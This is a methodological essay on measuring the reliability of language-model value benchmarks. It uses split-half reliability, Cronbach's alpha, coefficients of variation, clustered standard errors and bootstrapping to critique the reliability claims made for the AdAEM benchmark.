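Scores that subtract one quantity from another are especially prone to low split-half reliability. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) measures how well 33 models' stated confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. The overall score correlated at 0.868 between random halves of the questions. A contrast between subject areas (applied subjects minus the average of formal subjects and science) had a median correlation of only 0.249 over 50 splits. The middle half of those splits ran from 0.162 to 0.343, so a single split could have given either figure. Value scores are often differences too, such as when the model's overall average is subtracted from each score.

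Kahveci and colleagues simulated reaction-time experiments to find out how many splits are enough. In every condition they tried, 5,400 splits were enough to bring the average within 0.01 of its long-run value 95% of the time. Fewer were enough when the test was reliable or had many participants. Their smallest sample was 30 people, so a panel of 16 models may need more splits. They also found it better to average the raw correlations and then apply the length correction than to correct each correlation first.

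If a score is a plain sum or average over questions, the tester can calculate alpha once at the question level instead of repeatedly shuffling the questions into halves. Alpha is the average split-half reliability over every possible split.

### Random, odd-even and topic-based splits

Psychologists have often split tests without shuffling, either by putting odd-numbered questions in one half and even-numbered ones in the other, or by comparing the first half with the second. Both methods are easy to reproduce, but their results depend on the order of the questions.

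Pronk, Molenaar and colleagues (2021), in *Methods to split cognitive task data for estimating split-half reliability*, show how the choice of split can distort the estimate. In one dataset, from a sorting task that measures mental associations, two kinds of trial alternated, so the odd-even split put each kind in its own half and gave a reliability of 0.76. Balancing the kinds of trial across the odd-even halves gave 0.89, and 10,000 random splits averaged 0.82. In a second dataset, from a task that asks people to respond to some signals and hold back on others, the signals changed as the task went on, so the first and second halves contained different ones. Comparing those halves gave 0.84, while random splits averaged 0.92.

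Question order can affect a split-half estimate even when a language model answers each question in a fresh conversation and so can't get tired or learn as it goes. Many question files are sorted by topic or source, so comparing the first half with the second becomes a comparison between topics. If the file lists each statement next to its reverse-keyed twin, an odd-even split puts every reversed statement in the same half, and any tendency to agree with whatever the question says then pushes the two halves' scores in opposite directions. Shuffling the questions before splitting them removes both problems and takes one line of code.

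A topic-based split deliberately puts different topics in different halves. In the four-question example it gave 0.24, because how the models compare on religion predicts little about how they compare on family life. The mixed splits gave 0.71, since each half had one question on each topic. Dividing each topic's questions evenly between the halves is called stratified splitting, and it estimates how well the ranking would hold up on new questions with the same mix of topics. Both figures are valid, and which one to report depends on whether the benchmark's users care about the same mix of topics or about new topics.

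Stratifying usually makes less difference than the four-question example suggests. For the morale scale, Cronbach planned six splits in advance, matching the content of the two halves. Their reliability averaged 0.737, against 0.715 for all 126 splits. On the reasoning test, careful matching raised the average by 0.01 at most. But he advised dividing tests with clearly distinct parts into those parts before computing alpha. A benchmark that covers ten Schwartz values is such a test, so each value needs its own alpha. Stratifying by value is also sensible when the score subtracts a model's average over all questions, because a random fold might contain few questions on the value being scored and an uneven mix of questions on the others.

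For a benchmark whose users want to know about questions nobody has asked yet, a model's quirk on one particular question should count as error, and alpha computed from question folds treats it that way. Kahveci and colleagues tested alpha against a different standard. They simulated experiments in which people react to the same pictures many times. When they averaged each person's reactions to each picture and computed alpha from those averages, the result was often far below the correlation between two simulated runs of the experiment. Split-half estimates from random halves, with each picture balanced across the halves, matched that correlation without detectable bias. But both runs used the same pictures, so a person's consistent reaction to one particular picture counted as signal, and the low alphas are therefore not a reason to avoid using folds for such a benchmark.

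### What length does to alpha

When all the questions have equal variances, alpha depends on just two numbers, the number of questions n and the average correlation r between pairs of them. This version is called standardised alpha:

standardised alpha = n r / (1 + (n − 1) r)

It is the Spearman-Brown formula again, with a single question as the starting test. Keeping r fixed and adding questions gives the following values.

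| Questions | r = 0.001 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.991 |
| 10,000 | 0.91 | 0.990 | 0.999 |

When the correlation between questions is 0.01, knowing how the models compare on one question is almost no help in predicting how they compare on another. Alpha still passes 0.90 with 1,000 such questions and reaches 0.99 with 10,000.

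The total score over 10,000 such questions would rank the models reliably. The variance of a total over 100 questions is the sum of 100 variances and 9,900 covariances (counting each pair twice). Variation specific to one question contributes only to that question's variance, while variation that the questions share contributes to all the covariances. So the shared part grows with the square of the test's length, while the question-specific part grows only in proportion to the length. Cronbach worked through a hypothetical test in which 9% of each question's variance came from something common to all the questions, another 9% from one of five narrower themes, and 82% from the question alone. As that test gets longer, the common part approaches five sixths of the total score's variance.

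A high alpha on a long test doesn't show that the individual questions are good measures of the value. Contreras's scale for boldness (how original and opinionated a model says it is) has an alpha of 0.930 with only ten questions, which requires an average correlation of about 0.57 between them. If the average correlation were 0.01, a test would need about 1,300 questions to reach the same alpha. High correlations were to be expected among the ten, because Contreras wrote 240 questions of this type and kept the 100 that were most consistent with each other across five scales.

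Alpha computed over folds doesn't show how many questions the test contains. Five single questions would need an average correlation of about 0.95 to reach an alpha of 0.99. But if each of five folds holds 2,000 questions that correlate at 0.01, the folds correlate at 0.95 and alpha is also 0.99, the same value the table gives for 10,000 questions. Readers should therefore check how many questions are in each fold before interpreting a high alpha, and authors should report the average correlation between questions along with alpha.

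Adding questions also stops helping at some point if part of the error affects every question alike. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) covers models that work through a scaffold, the software that gives them tools and manages their steps. More tasks won't always fix an agent leaderboard, according to its subtitle. If a tester runs every model in one scaffold that happens to suit some of them, those models have an advantage on every task. Longer testing then measures the advantage more precisely instead of averaging it away, and alpha goes up because it counts anything consistent across tasks as signal.

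### Rankings and win rates

The fold calculations so far require the total score to be the sum of the fold scores. Otherwise, the variance of the total would not split into fold variances and covariances. Averages also work, since they are sums divided by a constant. Rankings and many kinds of win rate are not additive in this way, and for them alpha computed from five folds can differ systematically from alpha computed from ten.

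Suppose model A beats model B by one point per question on average, but the gap on a single question varies with a standard deviation of 20 points. A tester records which model has the higher average score. A wins about 52% of the time on one question, about 84% on a fold of 400 questions, and more than 99% on a fold of 2,500. A's chance of winning depends on the fold's length even though the models stay the same. The fold results don't add up to a fixed quantity, so neither the equality of fold and question alpha nor the Spearman-Brown correction is guaranteed.

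The algebra holds if the win rate is the share of individual questions on which A beats B, because that share is an average over questions. The algebra may fail if the win rate comes from ratings fitted to all the results together, as AdAEM's does, and the only way to find out by how much is to test it.

Researchers disagree about what to do instead. Pronk and colleagues suggest drawing two full-length tests from the original by sampling items with replacement, then correlating the two. This method needs no length correction, which in principle makes it safer for scores that aren't additive. In simulations, however, Kahveci and colleagues found that it strongly overestimated reliability, because many items land in both tests and make them alike.

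Kahveci and colleagues have the stronger argument. If a test were nothing but noise, its true reliability would be zero, but each model would still have some chance average on the questions it answered. Both resampled tests would reflect that average, so their scores would correlate at about 0.5. Pronk and colleagues' own results support this. On one dataset, random splits without replacement gave an average correlation of −0.10 between halves, while sampling with replacement gave 0.20.

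For a win-rate benchmark, a more cautious method is to split the questions at random, refit the ratings from scratch in each half, and report the average correlation between halves without correcting it. Repeating this with smaller and larger sets of questions shows whether longer tests help. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* takes a similar approach, drawing 500 random subsets of each size and correlating the ranking from each subset with the ranking from all the tasks. That correlation must approach 1 as the subset approaches the full set, so it is fairer to compare two subsets with no questions in common.

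## Computing the coefficient of variation across folds

The coefficient of variation needs only one row of the score table, so a tester can compute it for one model without looking at the others:

CV = standard deviation / mean

In the wide version of the four-model example, model A scored 70, 72, 68, 71 and 69 on the five folds. Its mean is 70, the squared deviations from the mean add up to 10, and dividing by 4 gives a variance of 2.5. The standard deviation is therefore 1.58 and the CV is 1.58/70, or 2.3%.

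Dividing by 5 instead of 4 would have given 2.0%. The larger divisor lowers any five-fold CV by about a tenth, but the choice of divisor doesn't affect alpha.

### Variation over what

The formula works on any list of positive numbers, and a value benchmark supplies several.

| Scores in the list | Meaning of a high CV |
|---|---|
| One model on several question folds | The model's level depends on which questions it gets |
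| One model on repeated runs | The model's answers change from run to run |
| Several models on the whole test | The models differ from each other |
| One model's scores for the ten values | The model favours some values far more than others |

A high CV across folds or runs is a problem because it means the scores are unstable. A high CV across models is useful in a benchmark meant to tell them apart, while a high CV across values describes a model's priorities and has no bearing on stability. Readers need to know which set of scores a paper used before they can interpret a figure like the 0.2845 that Duan and colleagues report.

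*AdaEva* (2026) tests candidate algorithms on a pool of problems and reports two CVs. "Across" is the CV of the candidates' average scores, and "Within" is the CV of each candidate's scores over the problems, averaged over candidates. In the four-model example, Across is 23% for the wide panel and 2.4% for the narrow one, while Within is about 3% for both.

Other papers compute the CV from repeated runs. *Automatic Evaluation of Healthcare LLMs Beyond Question-Answering* (2025) used 11 answers to each prompt, and *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) used 20 answers to prompts about political and moral views.

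A paper's description of its CV can also differ from the calculation behind its reported numbers. The methods section of *Evaluating Personality Traits in Large Language Models* describes the CV as a measure of variability over 100 runs, but the neuroticism CVs published for three models match the variation across questionnaires. GPT-4's average neuroticism scores on four of the study's questionnaires were 3.3, 3.6, 2.4 and 2.2. Their mean is 2.875 and their standard deviation (dividing by 4) is 0.589, which gives the published CV of 20.49%. The same calculation reproduces the published figures for GPT-4o mini (15.99%) and Llama 3.1 8B (33.69%).

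These CVs therefore measure disagreement between questionnaires, not how repeatable the answers were. The models ran at temperature 0 or 0.01, so a spread of 34% between runs would have been very surprising.

### A model's level and the models' order

| | CV in the wide panel | CV in the narrow panel |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| Model B | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Model C | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| Model D | 4.0% | 3.0% |
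| *Alpha for the panel* | *0.996* | *0.635* |

Alpha falls a long way between the two panels because it depends on the distances between models. The CVs, which each concern one model's level, hardly move. (The small changes in the CVs come from the means. Model D's standard deviation is 1.58 in both panels, divided by 40 in one and by 53 in the other.)

The opposite combination, a high alpha with a high CV, occurs when some folds raise or lower all the models' scores together. For example, every model in the wide panel might score 20 points higher on fold 1, 15 lower on fold 2, 10 higher on fold 3, 20 lower on fold 4 and 5 higher on fold 5.

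| Model | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Fold 4 | Fold 5 | Mean | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 57 | 78 | 51 | 74 | 70 | 23% |
| B | 80 | 48 | 68 | 39 | 65 | 60 | 27% |
| C | 70 | 33 | 62 | 29 | 56 | 50 | 36% |
| D | 60 | 26 | 49 | 22 | 43 | 40 | 40% |

Alpha is still 0.996, because adding the same number to every score in a column doesn't change the variance of the column or of the totals. The models also rank in the same order on every fold. But model A would score 51 if tested only on fold 4 and 90 if tested only on fold 1.

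A similar result appears in a real benchmark, *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), which gave twenty models 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible courses of action. The score is the share of answers on one side, such as the secular side rather than the sacred one. Averaged over all models, that share was 0.756 for scenarios about family and 0.549 for scenarios about science. The paper doesn't report alpha, but treating the seven themes as folds gives an alpha of about 0.94 for 18 of the models, with CVs from 5% to 25%.

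Part of that spread is due to small folds. Each theme has only 32 scenarios, and a model that picks the counted side 65% of the time would have a CV of about 13% over random folds of that size. Large random folds seldom raise or lower all the models' scores by much, because shuffling spreads every topic across the folds.

### Scales on which the CV fails

Dividing by the mean makes sense only if zero on the scale means none of the thing being measured. This is true of a share of answers but usually not of a rating scale. If a model's scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, the CV is 17%. If the same answers are coded from 0 to 4, the mean falls to 2 and the CV rises to 25%.

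Reversing the scale changes the CV too. Llama 3.1's CV for neuroticism falls from 33.69% to 26% if the tester reverses the scores and calls the trait emotional stability. A low mean also exaggerates differences between traits. GPT-4's standard deviation across the four questionnaires is 20% larger for neuroticism than for agreeableness, but its CV is 70% larger because its average neuroticism score is lower.

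The CV can mislead even when the score is a share of answers, if either side could have been the one counted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the counted side in about 84% of the GYROval scenarios, and its CV across the themes is 12%. If the benchmark had counted the other side, the mean would have been 16% and the CV 63%.

The CV does not work on scales that run through zero. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such scale as part of a method called Generative Psychometrics for Values. A language model splits a text into short value-laden statements, and another model estimates the probability that each statement supports or opposes a given value. The score is the probability of support minus the probability of opposition, averaged over the relevant statements, so it runs from −1 to 1.

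GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.93 on benevolence and −0.02 on power distance (acceptance of unequal power). If both scores had a standard deviation of 0.05 across folds, they would be equally stable, but the CVs would be 5% and −250%. Gemma 7B scored 0.0 on masculinity, so computing its CV would require dividing by zero. *Value Portrait* centres value scores by subtracting each model's overall average, which causes the same problem by moving the scores towards zero.

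For the same reason, *Automatic Evaluation of Healthcare LLMs* excluded a metric that can go negative from its CV calculations. On a signed scale, the tester can instead report the standard deviation in the score's own units. *VALUEFLOW* (2026), which rates texts for values on a scale from −10 to 10, uses the variance, the range and how often the sign flips.

Generative Psychometrics for Values has its own stability check, the share of single statements that point the same way as the model's overall score. This share was 87% across all values but only 58% for tradition. Much of that gap is expected because many models score close to zero on tradition, and a score near zero usually means supporting and opposing statements are almost balanced.

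### How fold size sets the CV

Scores on small folds vary more than scores on large ones, even if the model behaves identically throughout. Suppose a model says yes to half of a very large pool of yes-no questions. Over folds of 100 questions, the number of yeses has a standard deviation of 5, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calculates for right and wrong answers. The mean is 50, so the CV is 10%. For a fold of m questions and a model that says yes with probability p, the formula is

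CV = √((1 − p) / (p × m))

| Share of yes answers | Folds of 25 | Folds of 100 | Folds of 2,462 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 30% | 6% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 90% | 7% | 3% | 0.7% |

The right-hand column uses the size of AdAEM's folds. Dividing the same 12,310 questions into ten folds instead of five would raise the middle figure from 2.0% to 2.8%, although the benchmark would be just as precise. Alpha doesn't depend on the number of folds in this way, so a paper needs to give the fold size when it reports a CV but not when it reports alpha.

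The tester can also compare the observed CV with the value the formula predicts. If a model's CV over random folds is several times larger than predicted for yes-no answers at that fold size, the score is probably not a simple average over questions, or the CV measures variation across something other than one model's folds.

### A standard error for the whole test

The standard deviation across folds describes a test only one fifth as long as the full one, if there are five folds. When the full score is the average of k equal folds, its standard error is

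standard error = standard deviation across folds / √k

Model A's standard deviation of 1.58 points gives a standard error of 0.71 points, or 1% of its score. The standard error doesn't depend on how many folds the questions are split into. For the model that says yes half the time, the standard deviation is 1.01 percentage points across five folds of 2,462 questions and 1.42 across ten folds of 1,231, but dividing by √5 and √10 gives a standard error of 0.45 points in both cases.

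Five scores are very few for estimating a standard deviation. If fold scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed figure, which is 0.9 to 4.5 for model A's 1.58. If two equally stable models have fold scores that vary independently, one model's observed standard deviation will be at least twice the other's about one time in five.

A confidence interval for the score has to allow for this uncertainty. With five folds, it should extend 2.78 standard errors either side of the score instead of the usual 1.96, which gives 70 ± 2.0 for model A. With 100 folds, the interval for the standard deviation narrows to 0.88–1.16 times the observed value.

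### Working from single questions

When every question has its own score, the tester doesn't need folds at all. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool and computes

standard error = standard deviation of the question scores / √n

where n is the number of questions. For yes-no answers this becomes √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 0.45 points again for 12,310 questions at 50%. Random folds estimate the same quantity, but five fold scores give a much noisier estimate than thousands of question scores. Value scores are often graded, and Miller warns that the yes-no formula tends to make the error bars too wide for fractional scores.

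This standard error covers two kinds of randomness, which *Measuring all the noises* calls data noise (which questions the benchmark contains) and prediction noise (which answer the model gives). Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces only the prediction noise. In Miller's worked example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Two answers per question reduce the variance of the overall score by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

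Setting the temperature to 0 removes prediction noise with less computation, but in the same example the total variance is no lower than with a single answer at the original temperature. The model now gives its likelier answer every time, so each question scores exactly 0 or 1 and the variance between questions triples.

Repeated answers to the same question have to be averaged first, so that n in the formula is the number of questions. Didenko and colleagues point out that treating 30 runs of 225 scenarios as 6,750 independent answers would make the standard error about 5.5 times too small.

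Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, report two kinds of uncertainty separately. They gave five models the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements, four times in each of three languages. The standard deviation over the four runs measures how much the models' answers vary between runs, and resampling the statements measures how much a result depends on which statements are in the questionnaire.

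### Questions that come in groups

The standard error over questions assumes that the questions are independent. Benchmark questions often aren't, because several may come from one passage, template or controversy. If a model takes an unusual position on immigration, its answers to ten questions about immigration will all reflect it, so they provide much less information than answers to ten unrelated questions.

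Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error. To compute its square, Miller multiplies the two scores' deviations from the overall mean for every pair of questions in the same group, sums these products, divides by n², and adds the result to the ordinary squared standard error. The added term is large when grouped questions tend to score high or low together. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On two other tests, the ratios were 1.10 and 1.88.

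A simpler formula helps with planning. If each group has m questions and scores within a group correlate at ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With ten questions per topic and a correlation of 0.1, the standard error would be about 1.4 times as large.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of using fewer templates on a maths benchmark that generates many variants of each problem from a template. The standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 points for 100 problems from 100 templates and 9.2 points for 100 problems from 10 templates. With 10 templates, the usual 95% intervals were no wider, and they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

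Shuffling individual questions into folds hides the problem, because each fold gets a few questions from every topic. The folds then agree closely, and their spread gives the ordinary standard error, which is too small. The tester can avoid this by randomly assigning whole topics to folds.

### The bootstrap

Some scores have no simple formula for their standard error. A bootstrap handles them by imitating the construction of new tests:

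1. Draw n questions at random from the n in the benchmark, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Recompute the score from those questions.
3. Repeat a few thousand times.

The standard deviation of the recomputed scores is the standard error, and the middle 95% of the scores give a 95% interval. Kahveci and colleagues found that correlating two tests resampled this way inflates the reliability estimate, but here the tester only needs to measure how much one score varies.

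Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for plain averages and recommends it only for complicated scores or sampling schemes. AdAEM's win rates are a good candidate for the bootstrap, provided each repetition refits the ratings for the whole panel.

If the questions come in groups, the tester should resample whole groups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this by drawing each question together with all of its paraphrases. The method needs many groups. In Qiu's experiment, it raised coverage from 51% to 85% with ten templates, while widening the ordinary intervals by a factor estimated from other questions gave coverage of at least 93%.

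Confidence intervals can be too narrow on small tests even when the questions aren't grouped. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with answers scored right or wrong. With 100 questions, standard 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow on small tests.

The failure is worst when a model answers every question the same way. If it picks the secular option 20 times out of 20, the standard error, the bootstrap interval's width and the CV across folds are all zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions. The Wilson interval here runs from 84% to 100%. Twenty questions is not unusually few for an average score on one value.

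### Comparing two models

Computing a separate standard error for each model's average score can make a comparison between models look much less certain than it is. In the table with the shifted folds, model A leads model B by 10 points on average, and their standard errors are 7.1 and 7.3. Treating these errors as independent gives the gap a standard error of √(7.1² + 7.3²), or 10.2 points, so the lead looks like noise.

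But both models answered the same questions, and A's lead on the five folds was 10, 9, 10, 12 and 9 points. These differences have a standard deviation of 1.22, so the standard error of the gap is only 0.55 points. Miller recommends making this paired comparison question by question whenever two models take the same test. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for error bars on evaluations, supports paired and grouped data.

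The standard error of measurement derived from alpha also leaves out shared shifts. It is still 0.78 points in the table with the shifted folds, which is about right for judging gaps between models but would understate the uncertainty of model A's own score of 70 by a factor of nine.

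## Judging a reported coefficient

Duan and colleagues devote one paragraph and a short appendix to AdAEM's reliability. They conclude from an alpha of 0.8991 and a CV of 0.2845 that the benchmark gives stable results "without relying on test sample size or the specific form or topic" of its questions. Readers can check most of that conclusion with arithmetic once they know what kind of score the two figures describe.

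### How AdAEM arrives at a score

A search algorithm started with 1,535 general yes-no questions, such as whether a country needs a better migration policy, and ran for 1,500 rounds, favouring the topics that had worked best so far. In each round, language models wrote more specific versions of a question, four inexpensive models helped to refine them, and a panel of those four and five other models gave each question its final score. A question scored well if the nine models' answers expressed different values and gave different reasons, so the search directly rewarded disagreement within the panel.

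In the evaluation, each model answers yes, no or neutral and gives three supporting points. GPT-4o labels each point with whichever of the ten values it reflects, if any. An answer counts as expressing a value if any of its three points is labelled with it. Labelling errors therefore accumulate. If GPT-4o wrongly labels 5% of points as reflecting tradition, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly credit about 14% of answers with tradition.

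Duan and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a labeller. It scored about 93 out of 100 on 1,920 cases resembling the benchmark and about 87 on cases from other datasets. The higher score may be inflated, because other language models labelled those 1,920 cases and a filter based on confidence and voting probably removed many of the hard ones before people checked the rest.

TrueSkill then treats every question as a match, held separately for each value, in which the models that expressed the value beat the models that didn't. Each model has an estimated strength μ and an uncertainty σ, which the system updates after every match. The final score averages a model's chances against each of the others:

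win rate of model i = average over other models j of Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(2(β² + σᵢ² + σⱼ²)))

Here β accounts for match-to-match variation in performance, and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the gap in strength into a probability. Each pair's probabilities add up to 1, so the average win rate across models is always 50% on each value. One model can still score high on every value. OpenAI's o3-mini averages 76% across the ten values, with 98% on tradition and almost 100% on stimulation, although those two values conflict in Schwartz's theory.

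### What the five-fold check leaves out

Duan and colleagues evaluated five random folds of 2,462 questions separately and computed alpha and the CV from the results. They don't say what the rows in the table of results represented. The 16 models are the natural guess, but the rows could also have represented one model's ten values or all 160 combinations of model and value.

There is also only one alpha for ten separate scores. If it's an average over the ten values, it could hide a low alpha for one of them, since nine alphas of 0.95 and one of 0.44 would average 0.90.

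These figures come from the paper's first version (May 2025). In the version for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, Duan and colleagues removed the numbers of questions and models from the abstract and added a link to their code and questions. With these, other researchers could run the questions on a new panel of models and compute a separate alpha for each value, with models as the rows.

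### What an alpha of 0.90 implies

If the folds have equal variances, alpha gives the average correlation between them:

average correlation = alpha / (k − (k − 1) × alpha) = 0.8991 / (5 − 4 × 0.8991) = 0.64

Scores on one fold therefore predict about 41% of the variance in scores on another, which is modest for folds of nearly 2,500 questions. If the scores were plain averages over questions, the same formula with k = 12,310 would put the average correlation between single questions at about 0.0007. Win rates aren't plain averages, so this figure is only a rough guide, but it suggests that an alpha of 0.90 is unimpressive for a test this long.

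The same arithmetic undermines the claim about sample size. For additive scores, a reliability of 0.90 on the full benchmark implies 0.64 on one fold and 0.27 on 500 random questions. The check did not vary the sample size, because all five folds were equally large. A direct test would compare the rankings from pairs of non-overlapping subsets at several sizes, such as 300, 1,000 and 3,000 questions.

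Alpha is also an estimate from a small panel, and another 16 models would give a different figure. The psychometrician Leonard Feldt worked out a confidence interval for it in 1965:

lower limit = 1 − (1 − alpha) × F₉₇.₅

upper limit = 1 − (1 − alpha) × F₂.₅

F₉₇.₅ and F₂.₅ are the 97.5% and 2.5% points of the F distribution, a standard distribution for ratios of variances, with N − 1 and (N − 1)(k − 1) degrees of freedom. With 16 models as rows and five folds, the degrees of freedom are 15 and 60, F₉₇.₅ is 2.06, and F₂.₅ is 0.40. The 95% interval runs from 1 − 0.1009 × 2.06 to 1 − 0.1009 × 0.40, or 0.79 to 0.96.

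| Models in the panel | 95% interval for an alpha of 0.8991 over five folds |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| 16 | 0.79 to 0.96 |
| 44 | 0.84 to 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.86 to 0.93 |

More folds would hardly narrow the interval. With 16 models and every question as its own item, the lower limit only rises to 0.82.

Feldt's formula assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, that errors are about equally large on every fold, and that the models are independent draws from a larger population. The last assumption is the weakest here. Duan and colleagues list models from only eight developers, and found that models from the same family lean towards similar values. If each developer's models together provided only as much independent information as one model, the row for eight models would apply. Didenko and colleagues also warn that, with panels of 11 to 20 models, significance tests meant to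 give false alarms 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time.

Alpha can be almost undetermined when it is calculated from very few models. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), a set of five tasks on how well models judge their own reliability, has an alpha of 0.56 across its tasks, based on eight models. Feldt's interval for that alpha is −0.22 to 0.90. The paper counts only about five independent training lineages among the eight models, and a sample size of five widens the interval to −0.64 to 0.95. The paper appropriately calls the alpha "moderate but not validating" and the instrument exploratory.

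Alpha is a lower bound to reliability, as Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021) point out in *Rejoinder*, so the true reliability could be higher than a middling alpha suggests. But the bound applies to alpha in the whole population of respondents, and an estimate from 16 models can easily exceed the population value.

### What the CV of 0.2845 could be

A CV of 0.2845 is far too large for a simple share of one model's answers. A value that appears in half of a model's answers should have a CV of about 2% over random folds of 2,462 questions. Question sampling alone produces a CV of 28% only if the value appears in about 0.5% of answers, or 12 questions per fold. That is implausibly low as a typical rate on questions chosen to bring out values, particularly when one mention in three points is enough to count. The figure must therefore describe something else, which Duan and colleagues don't specify.

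The CV could describe how much each model's win rate varies across folds. Since win rates average 50%, a CV of 0.28 would then mean that a typical model's win rate has a standard deviation of about 14 points across folds. This would fit the reported alpha. A correlation of 0.64 between folds leaves 36% of the variance in fold scores as error, so an error of 14 points would go with a standard deviation of about 24 points between models. A spread that large is believable, given that o3-mini scores about 98% on tradition and Llama 3.1 8B scores 49%. But then the CV is evidence against stability, because a model's win rate would often move by 14 points or more when the questions changed.

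The CV could instead describe the spread between models or between values, neither of which bears on reliability. For example, o3-mini's ten published scores have a mean of 76.5 and a standard deviation of 18.6, so their CV is 24%, close to the reported figure. Duan and colleagues call the CV "moderate" and count it in the benchmark's favour, but none of these interpretations justifies doing so.

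### Form and topic

Random folds can't show that results are independent of topic, because shuffling gives every fold nearly the same mix of topics. If a topic makes up 10% of AdAEM's questions, each fold gets about 246 questions on it, give or take 13. The results would therefore be similar across folds even if they depended heavily on topic.

Duan and colleagues report that all the models' value scores differed notably between questions on technology and innovation and questions on philosophy and beliefs. For example, GLM, a Chinese model, scored high on security in questions about beliefs and lower in questions about technology. They present this as a strength of the benchmark because it detects values that shift with context. That's reasonable, but hard to reconcile with the claim that results don't depend on topic.

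The check didn't vary the form of the questions either. The search targeted yes-no questions throughout, and every model received the same instruction to state a position and list three points.

### Questions chosen to divide the panel

Choosing questions on which models disagree can raise alpha for those models, but it won't necessarily. Alpha rises when the same models score high on question after question, whereas AdAEM's search rewards any difference between models on a single question. If one question makes Claude look more traditional than GLM and the next does the opposite, both questions score well in the search, but the differences cancel out in the total.

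When models differ consistently, divisive questions make the differences easier to detect. Suppose that on generic questions a value appears in about 95% of answers, and the models' true rates have a standard deviation of one percentage point. A test of 100 such questions has a reliability of about 0.17. If divisive questions lower the average to 50% and widen the standard deviation to five points, the reliability of a 100-question test rises to 0.50, which is a real gain for that panel of models.

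Some of the disagreement may be peculiar to the nine models used in the search. Some may also be due to chance in the answers they gave, though that is probably a smaller problem. Duan and colleagues found that a model's opinions changed little when they sampled it repeatedly. They also used GPT-4o mini to label values during the search but GPT-4o for the evaluation, so the same labelling mistakes wouldn't always recur.

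Contreras checked for this kind of luck. He had selected his questionnaire's items using half of each model's runs, so he recomputed alpha on the other half. Alpha ranged from 0.931 to 0.972 across the five scales, almost the same as before. But both halves came from the same 25 models, so the check can't show whether the items would work as well on other models.

Testing that requires models that had no influence on the questions. Eleven models helped to make AdAEM's questions (the nine in the panel, plus o1 and o3-mini, which later helped to find more), so at least five of the 16 benchmarked models took no part, but most of these have close relatives among the models that did. For example, DeepSeek-V3 took no part, but DeepSeek-V2.5 was in the panel. Among the models that Duan and colleagues list, only Google's two Gemini models have no such relative, and two models are too few for a useful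 alpha.

A better test would divide the developers into two groups and run the search separately on each group's models to produce two sets of questions. Every model would then answer both sets. If each group's alpha is clearly higher on the questions selected using its own models, the selection has inflated alpha. The researchers should also compute alpha on an equal number of the original general questions. If the divisive questions still give a higher alpha than the general ones for models that weren't used to select them, the search has found differences that generalise.

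### Value Portrait and the wider record

*Value Portrait* avoids this problem because its items were selected using human volunteers' responses, not the tested models' answers. It also reports a separate alpha for each value, from 0.76 for tradition to 0.96 for power, so readers can see that tradition is measured least consistently. Tradition would need about 2.8 times as many items, all of the same quality, to reach an alpha of 0.90.

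It's less clear which models produced those alphas. Han and colleagues tested 44 models but don't say in their main text which ones they included in the calculation, and in their appendix they refer only to responses from multiple models. Didenko and colleagues reviewed four collections of test items, including *Value Portrait*, and list a "single model" Cronbach's alpha among the reliability evidence. If that alpha is the one for *Value Portrait*, their description conflicts with Han and colleagues' appendix.

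If the rows were all 44 models, Feldt's interval would be about 0.65 to 0.85 for tradition and about 0.94 to 0.98 for power. If the rows were one model's answers under the benchmark's six prompts, the interval for tradition would be about 0.38 to 0.96, and that alpha could not show that the items rank different models alike.

Didenko and colleagues reviewed fourteen instruments for measuring language models' values or cultural leanings and found reliability statistics for only three. One used its own stability measures, another used a coefficient of variation, and the third compared noise with signal. CDEval, the benchmark closest to Didenko and colleagues' own, assumed that answers would be stable across repetitions and didn't check.

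The evidence for the four item collections is too varied to compare. One reports Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters and so can't be compared with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.90, despite the shared name. None reports whether models keep the same ranking when the testing conditions change. Didenko and colleagues have an interest in pointing this out, since their own benchmark is built around that check, but they are right. A test with a missing statistic may still be reliable, but readers have no grounds for trusting small differences between its scores.

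### Where 0.70 and 0.90 come from

The usual threshold of 0.70 goes back to the psychometrician Jum Nunnally. Han and colleagues cite his 1978 textbook, *Psychometric Theory*, for it. Nunnally considered 0.70 enough only for early research, when a psychologist wants to know whether an idea is worth pursuing. For important decisions about individuals, he wanted at least 0.90 and preferably 0.95.

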